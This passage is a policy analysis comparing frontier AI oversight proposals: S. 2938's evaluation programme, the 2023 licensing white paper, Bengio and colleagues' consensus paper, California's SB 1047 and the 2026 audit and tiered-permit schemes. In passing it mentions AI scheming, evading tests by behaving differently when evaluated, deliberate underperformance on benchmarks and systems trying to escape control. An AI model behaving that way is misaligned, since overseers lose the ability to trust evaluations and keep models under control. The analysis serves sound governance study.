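The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition by rule, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, the resolution has to pass both houses and go to the president, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as amending the Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this mechanism as a way to keep the threshold up to date, and notes that better algorithms may put some high-risk systems below it. If a developer built a model as good at hacking as Astra with half the computation, the programme would not cover it until Congress had approved a new definition.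 The Center for AI Policy suggested letting the regulator move the threshold itself, which would have been faster but would have given an agency more power.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". A developer's obligations can therefore begin well before it has a system to sell.

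### The duty to take part

The bill's treatment of a dangerous model depends on Section 4, which requires covered developers to "participate in the program" and to give the Secretary, on request, the materials needed to carry it out. These may include the code, the training data, the weights and details of how they trained the model. Nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying with both duties. Anyone who breaks any of these rules must pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

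The minimum fine comes to $365 million over a year, and the bill sets no maximum. Biometric Update considers the figure high enough to hurt the largest companies and discourage them from treating it as a cost of doing business. That is doubtful for a developer whose model earns several million dollars a day, unless courts set fines far above the minimum. The bill also has no provision for ordering a developer to withdraw a model.

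The bill defines "deploy" as to release, sell or otherwise provide access to the system "outside the custody of the developer", including by open-source release. A developer that uses a model only inside the company has not deployed it, however powerful the model is. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written in a personal capacity for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, supports the bill but counts this as a missed opportunity. It argues that developers should disclose information before training begins and before internal use, since a dangerous model may exist for some time before anybody sells it.

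The criticism is right about automatic disclosure, because developers have to hand over materials only when the Secretary requests them. But the definition of a covered developer includes companies preparing a training run, so the Secretary could ask about a model early. It is unclear whether a partly trained model is already an "advanced" system, because the bill's definition of that term refers to a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations.

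The bill does not define "participate". The programme's first task is to "offer" testing, but no provision requires the testing to finish, or even to start, before the developer may deploy. Read literally, the bill lets a company that has joined the programme and answered every request release its model while government testers are still working on it. A Secretary might argue that participating includes waiting for the results, but the developer would reply that Congress could easily have written that requirement into the bill and did not.

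### A dangerous model under the bill

The tests would measure how likely an AI system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (an AI deceiving its designers or operators), and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. Testers would have to use jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) at least as strong as those they expect in the real world, and red teams as expert as sophisticated attackers. Independent outsiders would also run assessments where feasible.

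With the weights, government testers could measure what a model does with its filters off, and then how well the filters hold when on. This would let them collect both inability evidence and safeguard evidence on the same model without relying on the developer's figures. For a model like Astra, a licensing authority would need the safeguard evidence.

The bill gives nobody the job of acting on the results, however. A developer whose model did badly would go through the following steps:

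1. The developer trains a model above the threshold, joins the programme and supplies the code and weights when the Secretary asks for them.
2. The government's red team gets the model to produce a working attack on the systems of a power company.
3. The programme gives the developer a formal report that identifies the risk and the safety measures. It may also develop recommended containment protocols.
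4. The developer reads the report and decides not to follow the recommendations.
5. The developer releases the model. It has participated and supplied the materials, so the ban on deployment does not apply to it.
6. The Department of Energy analyses the result in its next plan for Congress.

If another developer trains a model above the threshold and refuses to hand over its training data, it may not deploy the model and owes at least $1 million a day for as long as it refuses, even if the model is too weak to threaten anything. The sanction therefore depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on how dangerous the model is.

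The bill requires the developer to show that it took part, but does not require anyone to show that the model is safe or unsafe. The default favours release. The bill does not prohibit a clearly capable model or state what evidence besides incapacity would allow its release. It also does not delegate the question, because the Secretary can recommend standards to Congress but has no stated power to impose them. On the reading test, the bill therefore counts as silent on such models.

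The definition of an adverse incident may help to explain why the sponsors did not ban models likely to cause one. It includes "loss of control", which covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Every large model does this sometimes, so a ban on models with any likelihood of an incident would have covered all of them. A narrower ban would have required a shorter list of dangers and a pass mark for each, and the sponsors had neither in 2025.

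The results would not necessarily embarrass the developer either, because the testing is classified, the formal report goes to the participating companies, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. Blumenthal promised that the programme would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", and the 2023 framework had included a public database of models and incidents, but the 2025 text has no equivalent. Patrick Coyle (2025), a blogger who follows security legislation, points out the opposite problem in *Review*, that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing the information on its own initiative or under a freedom of information request. Existing exemptions for classified material and trade secrets would probably protect much of it.

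### Press accounts of an approval requirement

The bill contains no safety criteria and no clearance process, although several reports implied that a model would have to pass an evaluation. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* says the bill would keep a model off the consumer market until it "meets the bill's required safety criteria", and that the fine would run for every day that a tool operates "without government clearance". Nextgov's examples of what the criteria would examine, training data and model weights, come from the bill's list of materials that a developer must hand over.

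Opponents of the bill read it the same way. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, says that developers would submit their models for "testing and approval before deployment". It quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Biometric Update describes most of the provisions accurately but later refers to "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* is more accurate, though it says systems would be "sidelined" until the developer shows that the product complies with the programme, whereas the bill requires the developer to comply and sets no requirements for the product.

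The sponsors described the bill more carefully. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* summarises a memo from them, under which developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements. The press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), likewise describes a duty to submit product information before deploying. Hawley said the purpose was to keep Congress and the American people "better informed about potential risks".

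The word "veto" has some basis, because the Secretary decides what to request and a developer that cannot satisfy a request may not deploy. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary and has no appeal procedure, so a hostile department could delay a model it disliked by repeatedly requesting more documents. Coyle concludes that the bill "does not actually allow" regulatory oversight by the department, but he thinks that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine amounts to regulation in practice. He expects the disclosure requirement to become active regulation, partly because no clause forbids that.

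Both points concern how a determined official could use the bill, and neither amounts to the rule that the press described. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to do it indirectly, through a dispute over documents, and a developer that had handed over everything would have a strong case in court. The bill would not require any official to try to stop such a model.

### The plan for a later law

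The bill mentions licensing only where it requires a plan for a permanent framework. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress this plan, a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI systems. It must analyse the test results, including any signs that systems can serve as weapons, replicate themselves, scheme or automate AI development. It must then recommend "evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures", matched to the risks the tests identified.

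The plan would therefore have to include "licensing requirements". The Secretary would also have to outline ways of monitoring hardware and cloud computing, suggest whether the permanent system needs a new agency or more money, and update the plan at least once a year. One clause, which comes close to covering the case of a clearly capable model, requires "clearly articulated options" for dealing with "scenarios of imminent concern identified through testing". These are options for Congress, which would have to pass another law before anyone could use them against a developer.

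The bill goes furthest on superintelligence. It defines this as AI that has, or that somebody could easily give, three characteristics together:

- It operates autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

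If such a system seems likely to arise, the programme must propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalisation would mean the government taking ownership of the technology or the companies that make it.

Reason called this clause ominous, while the MIRI author welcomed it as proof that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. The clause does little, since it lets the Secretary propose nationalisation but not carry it out. It also leaves a large gap, because a model that can break into a bank but is poor at most other work does not meet the definition of superintelligence. For that model, the bill provides only a report and a line in an annual plan.

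The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The duty to participate and the ban on deployment both depend on the programme, so they would in effect end with it. Unless Congress had passed a permanent law by then, developers would again face no federal condition under this Act on releasing any model.

### The case for gathering evidence first

The best defence of the bill is that its sponsors meant it as a first stage. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data and lessons so that regulatory decisions are based on empirical testing. The MIRI author says it creates "understanding today so that we can take action tomorrow", and lists what a later law could build on: a working example of compulsory evaluation, technical staff who can assess models, a precedent for imposing costs on developers, and regular reports to Congress. The author concedes that the bill does not by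 itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

This defence has considerable merit. CSET had argued that the government could not license firms until it had defined the harms, and in 2025 nobody could have given a well-founded figure for the acceptable failure rate of a model's filters. A department that had tested ten frontier models with the filters on and off would be better placed to set one. MacKenzie praises the bill on similar grounds in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saying that its testing before deployment generates data for future regulation.

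Tests without an immediate penalty might also produce better evidence. A developer that would lose its licence if its model succeeded at a dangerous task has a reason to submit a version that performs badly, or to withhold information about how to elicit the model's full abilities. The weak results would look like evidence of inability. Under S. 2938 the developer has less reason to do this, although it may still worry about the licensing law that the results are supposed to inform.

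Timing is the main difficulty with the defence. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Hawley introduced it, the first plan would have been due by 24 September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. The government would probably have had its own tests of Astra, which would have been valuable, but it would have had no new power over the release. Congress would then have needed months or years to turn the plan into a licensing law, while developers trained more models.

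Coyle also notes that the bill provides no new funding, though the programme would need red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Blumenthal himself had worried about an underfunded agency at the 2023 hearing. The plan may suggest additional funding, but only after the department has done the first round of testing without it.

The 2025 bill also omits two sources of evidence that the 2023 framework would have required, incident reports and developers' tests of their own models. The bill defines an adverse AI incident at length but does not require developers to report one. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, has cautioned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and wants developers to report problems that appear after release.

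The defence does not require the government to allow the release of a dangerous model while the programme gathers data. Congress could add a clause letting the Secretary hold back a model if tests showed a specified danger, and the programme would still collect the same data. The sponsors may have left this clause out because of political caution, since critics denounced the bill as a veto even without it. But without the clause, the defence works only for models released after Congress passes the next law.

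### The bill in late 2026

S. 2938 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sits on that committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, became a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June the *S. 2938* page on Legisletter, an online bill tracker, still listed the referral as the latest action.

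The Hugging Face break-in that July gave the sponsors a new argument. In September they wrote to the congressional leadership asking for a vote. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They do not appear to have revised the bill, since Solender's article links to the version of September 2025. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax.

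By this time some supporters of S. 2938 wanted more than the bill contains. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that any AI law should let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also wanted independent examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". S. 2938 sets no such standards, and its ban does not cover internal use. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were also negotiating a separate draft that would give the government that power.

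Hawley himself turned to liability. At a hearing on 30 September, he argued that AI agents are products and that companies should pay when reckless design causes serious harm (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He rejected proposals to give the companies a part in writing the rules. In October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill does not revise S. 2938 or require a licence. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

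That rule does apply to a clearly capable model, and it would change the effect of S. 2938 if Congress passed both. A Department of Energy report that an agent can break into a power company would be good evidence that the developer knew. The developer could still release the agent, but it would risk liability if it ignored the report. Liability for what a company knows also gives it a reason to avoid finding out, and compulsory government testing would make that harder. Even so, a court would mostly wait until after a hacking offence or attempt to decide whether the safeguards had been reasonable, whereas a licensing authority would have to decide before release.

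The November election gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and report that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, with Blumenthal in the majority party and Hawley in the minority.

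## Researchers' proposals in which the assessed risk decides release

S. 2938 would give the government test results without any rule for acting on them. Two years earlier, in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had proposed such a rule in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Under their proposal, a model's assessed risk would decide whether, and under what restrictions, its developer could release it. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would themselves need licences. Not every author endorsed every claim.

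### Where licensing fits in the 2023 paper

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The word "could" means that a model comes under the rules because nobody yet knows what it can do. This avoids a difficulty in Altman's scheme, which might have required a licence only for models with dangerous capabilities and then refused it because they had them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, as a simple way to identify frontier models in advance, though none of the definitions they considered fully satisfied them.

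Their regulatory scheme has three building blocks:

1. Processes for writing safety standards and keeping them up to date.
2. Registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing.
3. Ways of making developers comply with the standards.

Licensing is the most demanding option in the third block, which also includes voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that punishes developers after they break the rules. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 would be too burdensome.

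A licence to deploy would be "granted and sustained" if the developer showed that it complied with a set of safety standards. The paper's first draft of those standards includes the rule linking risk to release. An agency would therefore refuse or withdraw a licence if the developer did not comply with the standards, and that rule would bind developers only if the agency adopted it as one of them.

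The authors also considered a licence to develop a model, because somebody might steal a model before release and because companies use their models internally. Its conditions might include protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run, all of which are process conditions.

### Four findings and what follows from each

Under the draft standards, the developer assesses which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts check the assessment, which then leads to one of four results. Anderljung and colleagues illustrate these mostly with examples from biology.

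| Finding | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely, even if people substantially enhance the model later | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions |
| Testers found no severe risk, but notable uncertainty remains | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release it, limit who can receive the weights, and monitor it closely for perhaps 12 months |
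| Some uses carry severe risks and others are safe | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it behind state-of-the-art safeguards, and test how reliable they are |
| The developer cannot reduce severe risks with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own | Keep it off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

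A developer needs evidence that the model is incapable of severe harm to release it without restrictions, with a wide margin for later improvements. The rule for uncertain cases is more generous. If the developer has looked for a severe danger and not found one, but cannot rule it out, the model can still be sold. After a monitoring period, the regulator could reclassify it as posing no severe risk unless clear evidence of danger had appeared, so the default favours release. A year with no detected harm would be good evidence about ordinary customers, but much weaker evidence about a skilled attacker trying to avoid notice.

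A clearly capable model could fall under either of the last two rules. Anderljung and colleagues would not refuse a model for its capability alone, since they would allow the model that predicts dangerous pathogens to be sold if its safeguards were good enough. Later proposals for tiered permits include a prohibited top tier.

### What the safeguards would have to achieve

The paper's examples of safeguards are identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on certain applications, release for beneficial applications only, strict monitoring, and extra training that makes the model more likely to refuse. Anderljung and colleagues also ask for a rigorous assessment of whether the safeguards are reliable, so their proposal is more than a process condition.

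The paper sets no pass mark for that assessment. The closest it comes is a rule against release when the developer cannot mitigate the risks "with sufficiently high confidence". The same phrase must also set the limit on how much danger safeguards can excuse, but the paper does not specify how high the confidence should be or who decides. An agency could cite the phrase either to license or to refuse a model whose filters stop nine in ten dangerous requests.

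Evidence of trustworthiness has a smaller role. The controllability assessment would collect some, including evidence on whether the model can deceive its evaluators, but the paper describes this as an open area of research.

These proposals count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without it. This sensibly excludes a model that repeats what is already in textbooks. But once one company sells a model that can write working exploits, a rival can argue that its own equally capable model adds little risk. Each approval would then make the next one easier to get, even if the first had been a mistake.

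Under the rule, the model "should not be deployed", but this refusal need not be permanent. The paper calls for methods for reclassifying models as new information arrives, and better safeguards could move a model into the category that may be sold. But it describes no procedure for applying again, and its suggestion that the developer consider deleting the model implies that its authors expected some models never to qualify. Legally, the rule is only a recommendation until a legislature or agency makes it a condition of a licence. The developer could keep experimenting with the model, cautiously and in consultation with independent experts, and regulators might or might not require approval for that.

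Clymer and colleagues complained in 2024 that the 2023 paper "vaguely" described the evidence developers should provide, and called its requirements "nebulous". The paper's release rules are more specific than the one phrase they quoted, about assessments "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability", but the complaint is right that the rules leave the required level of confidence vague, which matters most for a capable model. Clymer and colleagues proposed that evaluators set an acceptable probability of catastrophe for a fixed period of deployment. They gave 0.1% as an example, with a lower figure for worse catastrophes. The developer would need a new assessment to extend the period. A regulator could add such a number to the 2023 rules without changing anything else, although nobody has shown how to estimate the failure rate of a set of safeguards that precisely.

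### Whether a developer could lose its licence during training

Soon after publication, a critic in an online forum raised a different objection, saying that the paper seemed half-hearted about licensing and did not discuss when a developer should stop a training run. A co-author answered that the passage on licensing did allow for an agency to oversee development, but conceded that the paper did not emphasise this. The critic replied that the paper treated oversight as valuable for the information it would give regulators and left out its more direct use in catching violations. With proper oversight, the critic argued, a developer that broke the rules could lose its licence during a training run.

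Anderljung and colleagues' proposal leaves room for a supervisory authority to revoke a licence during training, though it doesn't describe this. The authority can revoke licences, and a developer with a development licence would hold it throughout training. They also suggest that developers might have to test copies of the model saved partway through, which would give the authority some evidence to act on before the run ended.

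Revocation, though, is a penalty for breaking the standards, and a developer that runs the required test and finds that a saved copy can design a pathogen has complied with them, so the threat of revocation would not make it stop the run. The paper's suggested additional practices include predicting a model's capabilities before training and acting early to avoid dangerous ones, but it has no rule that a bad result halfway through must end the run. The critic had pointed out this gap in the first post, giving alarming results in tests for dangerous capabilities as an example of a reason to stop a run.

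Anderljung said in the discussion that he thought something like licensing or prior approval would be necessary for releases, and ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models. He believed a more intense version of the paper's proposal was needed, and explained that papers with many co-authors often end up with weaker recommendations.

### Bengio and colleagues on licensing and halting

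*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) that *Science* published in May 2024, puts the burden of proof on developers. They argue that governments cannot treat powerful systems as "safe unless proven unsafe", because tests "can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out", and because governments might not develop enough expertise to do the testing themselves. Developers would instead submit safety cases. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts and auditors to check the cases, and hold developers liable for safety claims that later proved false.

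Bengio and colleagues thought this approach could win support from people who disagree about the future of AI, since "it is easier to demonstrate a system is safe when its capabilities are limited". People who expect AI to stay weak can therefore expect the requirements to stay light. Safety is harder to demonstrate for a clearly capable model, and they were pessimistic about the evidence that would have to replace inability. They warned that advanced systems may behave differently when tested, which undermines evidence of trustworthiness. They also expected capable systems to get around human-made defences eventually, which undermines evidence from safeguards. They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on these problems and on ethical use.

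Licensing comes in where the paper discusses "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that could escape human control. Governments "must be prepared to license their development", and to do several other things:

- restrict how much autonomy the systems have in important social roles
- halt their development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities"
- require access controls and security strong enough to resist state hackers

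These measures would last "until adequate protections are ready", so a halt would be a delay of unknown length that other evidence could end. A dangerous capability would be enough to halt both development and release. A developer that found one halfway through training could therefore have to stop even though it had broken no rule, which fills the gap in the 2023 white paper.

The proposal's weakness is that Bengio and colleagues asked governments only to "be prepared to" license and halt AI development, and did not draft a law that would do it. They did want policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", and they named capabilities that auditors should look for, including breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. A legislature could turn that list into triggers fairly easily, but would find it harder to define "adequate"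 protections, which the paper leaves to governments.

### What SB 1047 required when a developer could not rule out danger

California's legislators were writing a law on the same problem during those months. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) contained the "positive safety determination" that Clymer and colleagues also criticised. No official had to approve a model, so it was not a licensing bill. The developer made the determination itself and certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could seek civil penalties from violators.

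The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models of similar performance. Before training one, a developer had to consider whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities were those that would make any of the following significantly easier:

- using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to cause mass casualties
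- doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- doing at least $500 million of damage through an AI model's own conduct, where that conduct would be a crime if a person did it
- threats of comparable severity

The determination depended entirely on the model lacking hazardous capabilities. A developer had to allow for changes that others might make to the model after training, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards", so a model that was harmless only because of its filters could not qualify. A developer could also make the determination by comparison, if its model would be less capable than a model that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

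The comparison was also stricter than the one in the 2023 white paper. A capability was hazardous if the harm would be much harder to cause without access to "a covered model". Read literally, this means any covered model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's covered model was just as dangerous.

Developers that could not make the determination had another route:

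1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would prevent critical harm.
2. It could not start training if "an unreasonable risk" remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.
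3. After training, it had to test the model and see whether it could now make the determination.
4. If it still could not, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before commercial, public or widespread use, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.

A clearly capable model could therefore go on sale if its safeguards were good enough. The bill also protected developers that had wrongly, but in good faith, judged a model harmless. They would not be in violation if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they had met the requirements for models not judged harmless.

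The bar on release was narrower than the bar on training. It covered the risk that "an individual" might use the model's capabilities, but omitted the phrase about the model itself. A developer worried about what its model might do on its own had to stop before training, but the release clause did not expressly require it to withhold the finished model. The safety protocol would still have applied, so the omission may have been a drafting error.

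SB 1047 came closer than S. 2938 to settling whether a clearly capable model could be released, because it would have barred release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk", which is an outcome condition. But the developer would have judged the risk first, and a court would have reviewed that judgement only if the attorney general sued. A developer that honestly could not tell whether the remaining risk was unreasonable could have released the model and risked a lawsuit.

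In a later version of the bill, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, instead of requiring them to rule it out. In June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption and adding third-party audits from 2028. Without the exemption, a developer with strong evidence that its model lacked hazardous capabilities would have the same basic duties as one whose model could write cyberweapons, although the evidence would still help show that the risk was reasonable.

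In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the bar on release still applied to commercial and public use but did not mention private use, so its effect on companies that kept a model in-house was unclear. According to Brookings, the final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and models fine-tuned for more than $10 million. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*).

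### The audit proposals of 2026

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, revived the proposal for audits in a stronger form. Models above a compute threshold would undergo compulsory third-party audits. Coin Insider reports that the audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared them with the certification of aeroplanes, and wrote that the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". The power to reverse a release would let a government withdraw a model that turned out to be more capable than its auditors had thought. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did not repeat the demand for such a power.

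Another 2026 proposal, posted to an online forum, covers capable models in more detail. It would begin in California and apply to the ten or twelve largest developers, roughly those spending at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would submit a safety case to an independent auditor, who would judge it against an external standard. The audit would cover the system as the developer supplies it, including the software around the model and any tools the model can access.

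The auditor would clear the release if the case was strong. If the case was weak for the model's capability profile, the developer, who bears the burden of proof, would have to wait until it could show that it was managing the risk adequately. The demands rise with capability, so evidence that is enough for a weak model may not be enough for a strong one. On the reading test, this proposal accepts evidence other than incapacity and holds the model back by default. Its author presents it as a substitute for a pause, since a standard that no developer can meet would stop releases without a declared ban.

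Two other schemes from the same year show why both features matter. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires leading developers to undergo annual independent audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company whose framework permits the release of a clearly capable model passes if it follows the framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a different weakness in a framework that requires a government evaluation before release. The evaluators cannot block the model, and the developer may release it if the evaluators miss their deadline.

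Under the forum proposal, the developer would bear the burden of delays, which gives it a reason to invest in evidence. The proposal would also let an overworked or hostile auditor keep a safe model off the market. To guard against bias, it would compare auditors' performance with that of government institutes, pay outsiders who find problems the auditors missed, and have an expert committee loosen the standard as well as tighten it. These measures would do little to reduce delays caused by a backlog of audits.

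An audit before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework on which the proposal draws, recommends that audits cover internal deployment and how a company makes safety decisions. The proposal leaves controls on training as an open question, though it accepts that a model able to improve itself could be dangerous before anyone tries to release it. It also leaves open how auditors should deal with models that recognise a test, and which harms, at what probability and over what period, should be enough to stop a release.

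## Tiered permits proposed by the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute

Two advocacy groups have drafted schemes in which a developer must prove more as its model becomes more capable. The Center for AI Policy advised Hawley and Blumenthal in 2023 to let their oversight body adjust its own thresholds, and wrote a complete bill in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a table of risk tiers in 2025. The institute's scheme requires a mathematical proof before release for the most capable models that a developer may lawfully build, and prohibits training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation.

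### The tiers of the Responsible Advanced AI Act

The Center for AI Policy wrote its bill as model legislation, which any legislator could adopt. Its page for the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), dated 11 March, linked the bill to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. The Center launched the bill publicly on 9 April with *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft then had no sponsors in Congress, according to a news report in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong forum post.

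The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head would need Senate confirmation. The agency would deal with AI systems in four tiers of concern, which thezvi, in *RTFB*, goes through section by section:

- **Low concern (Tier 1).** These systems "do not have any capabilities that are likely to pose major security risks". At first the agency would put every system with a final training run below 10²⁴ FLOP in this tier. Their developers have no duties.
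- **Medium concern (Tier 2).** These systems probably lack any such capability, but there is a small chance that they will acquire one. At first the tier would take in every system at or above 10²⁴ FLOP that does not belong higher up. The developer registers a training plan and tests the system every month.
- **High concern (Tier 3).** These systems have at least one such capability, or have capabilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The developer needs permits.
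- **Extremely high concern.** The agency would write the definition within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

A clearly capable model is a Tier 3 system by definition. Tier 3 also includes frontier models whose dangers nobody yet understands, so the developer of such a model could not avoid the permits by showing that its tests had found no dangers.

Evidence that a model is incapable of harm matters most at the boundary between Tier 2 and Tier 3. If a system in training scores 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, the developer must report this and stop training, because the system now counts as high concern. S. 2938 does not require developers to act on test results.

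Monthly testing is slow for this purpose. The cluster of 100,000 chips that would reach S. 2938's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve days would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and could reach the threshold before the first monthly test. A run that large would probably have produced a frontier model in 2024 and so needed a permit from the start, but someone would have had to judge that before the run began.

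A developer might also deliberately make its model do badly on the benchmarks to stay in Tier 2. The bill makes this a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. thezvi thinks it should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application or worse.

The compute rule for Tier 1 is a cruder kind of evidence that a model is unable to cause serious harm. A small system specialised in designing pathogens would at first count as low concern, whatever it could do, because its training used little compute.

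### Four permits and a score

A developer with a high-concern system needs a separate permit for each of four activities:

- **Hardware.** The permit covers a particular collection of chips. The agency looks at the owner's checks on customers, its cybersecurity and its protection against theft.
- **Training.** The permit covers a particular system. The developer specifies the maximum capabilities it intends, explains why they are safe, predicts how they will develop and plans what to do if the prediction is wrong, including a full halt. It must also plan for the system trying to escape.
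- **Model weights.** The permit covers possession of one set of weights. The agency considers how dangerous they are and how well the holder can prevent theft.
- **Deployment.** The permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and the developer must reapply if either changes substantially.

The deployment permit suits a model that would be dangerous if widely available but is useful to a few users. For example, a developer could apply to sell a hacking model only to vetted cybersecurity defenders, and would need another permit to offer it to the public.

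The training permit partly supplies the rule that critics found missing from Anderljung and colleagues' white paper. If a model turned out far stronger than predicted partway through training, its developer would have a plan on file for that. A developer that knowingly broke its permit's conditions would commit a felony.

The agency would score several kinds of evidence when deciding whether to allow deployment. Trustworthiness evidence is evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions. Safeguard evidence consists of plans for monitoring the system, shutting it down and preventing dangerous modifications. The agency would also score how dangerous the system is, including whether it could help with biological weapons or hacking, speed up AI development, or survive and spread on its own.

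thezvi reports no words in the bill that oblige the agency to refuse a permit at a particular score, capability or level of risk. The agency would write the scoring rules and decide what it takes to pass. Suppose it scored seven factors from 0 to 10 and issued a permit at 45 points out of 70. A model with 0 for its danger in biology and hacking, and 8 for everything else, would total 48 and get the permit. The same model would fail if the agency also set a minimum for each factor. Either rule would be consistent with the bill as thezvi describes it. On the reading test, then, the bill accepts other evidence for a clearly capable model and delegates the question of how much is enough.

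The agency could require precautions such as outside audits, penetration testing, limits on computation and insurance. It could also score the applicant's resources and reputation. thezvi takes this to mean that a developer could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. He accepts the reason for the scoring, which is that purely technical rules are easy to game, but expects an agency with so much discretion to favour insiders.

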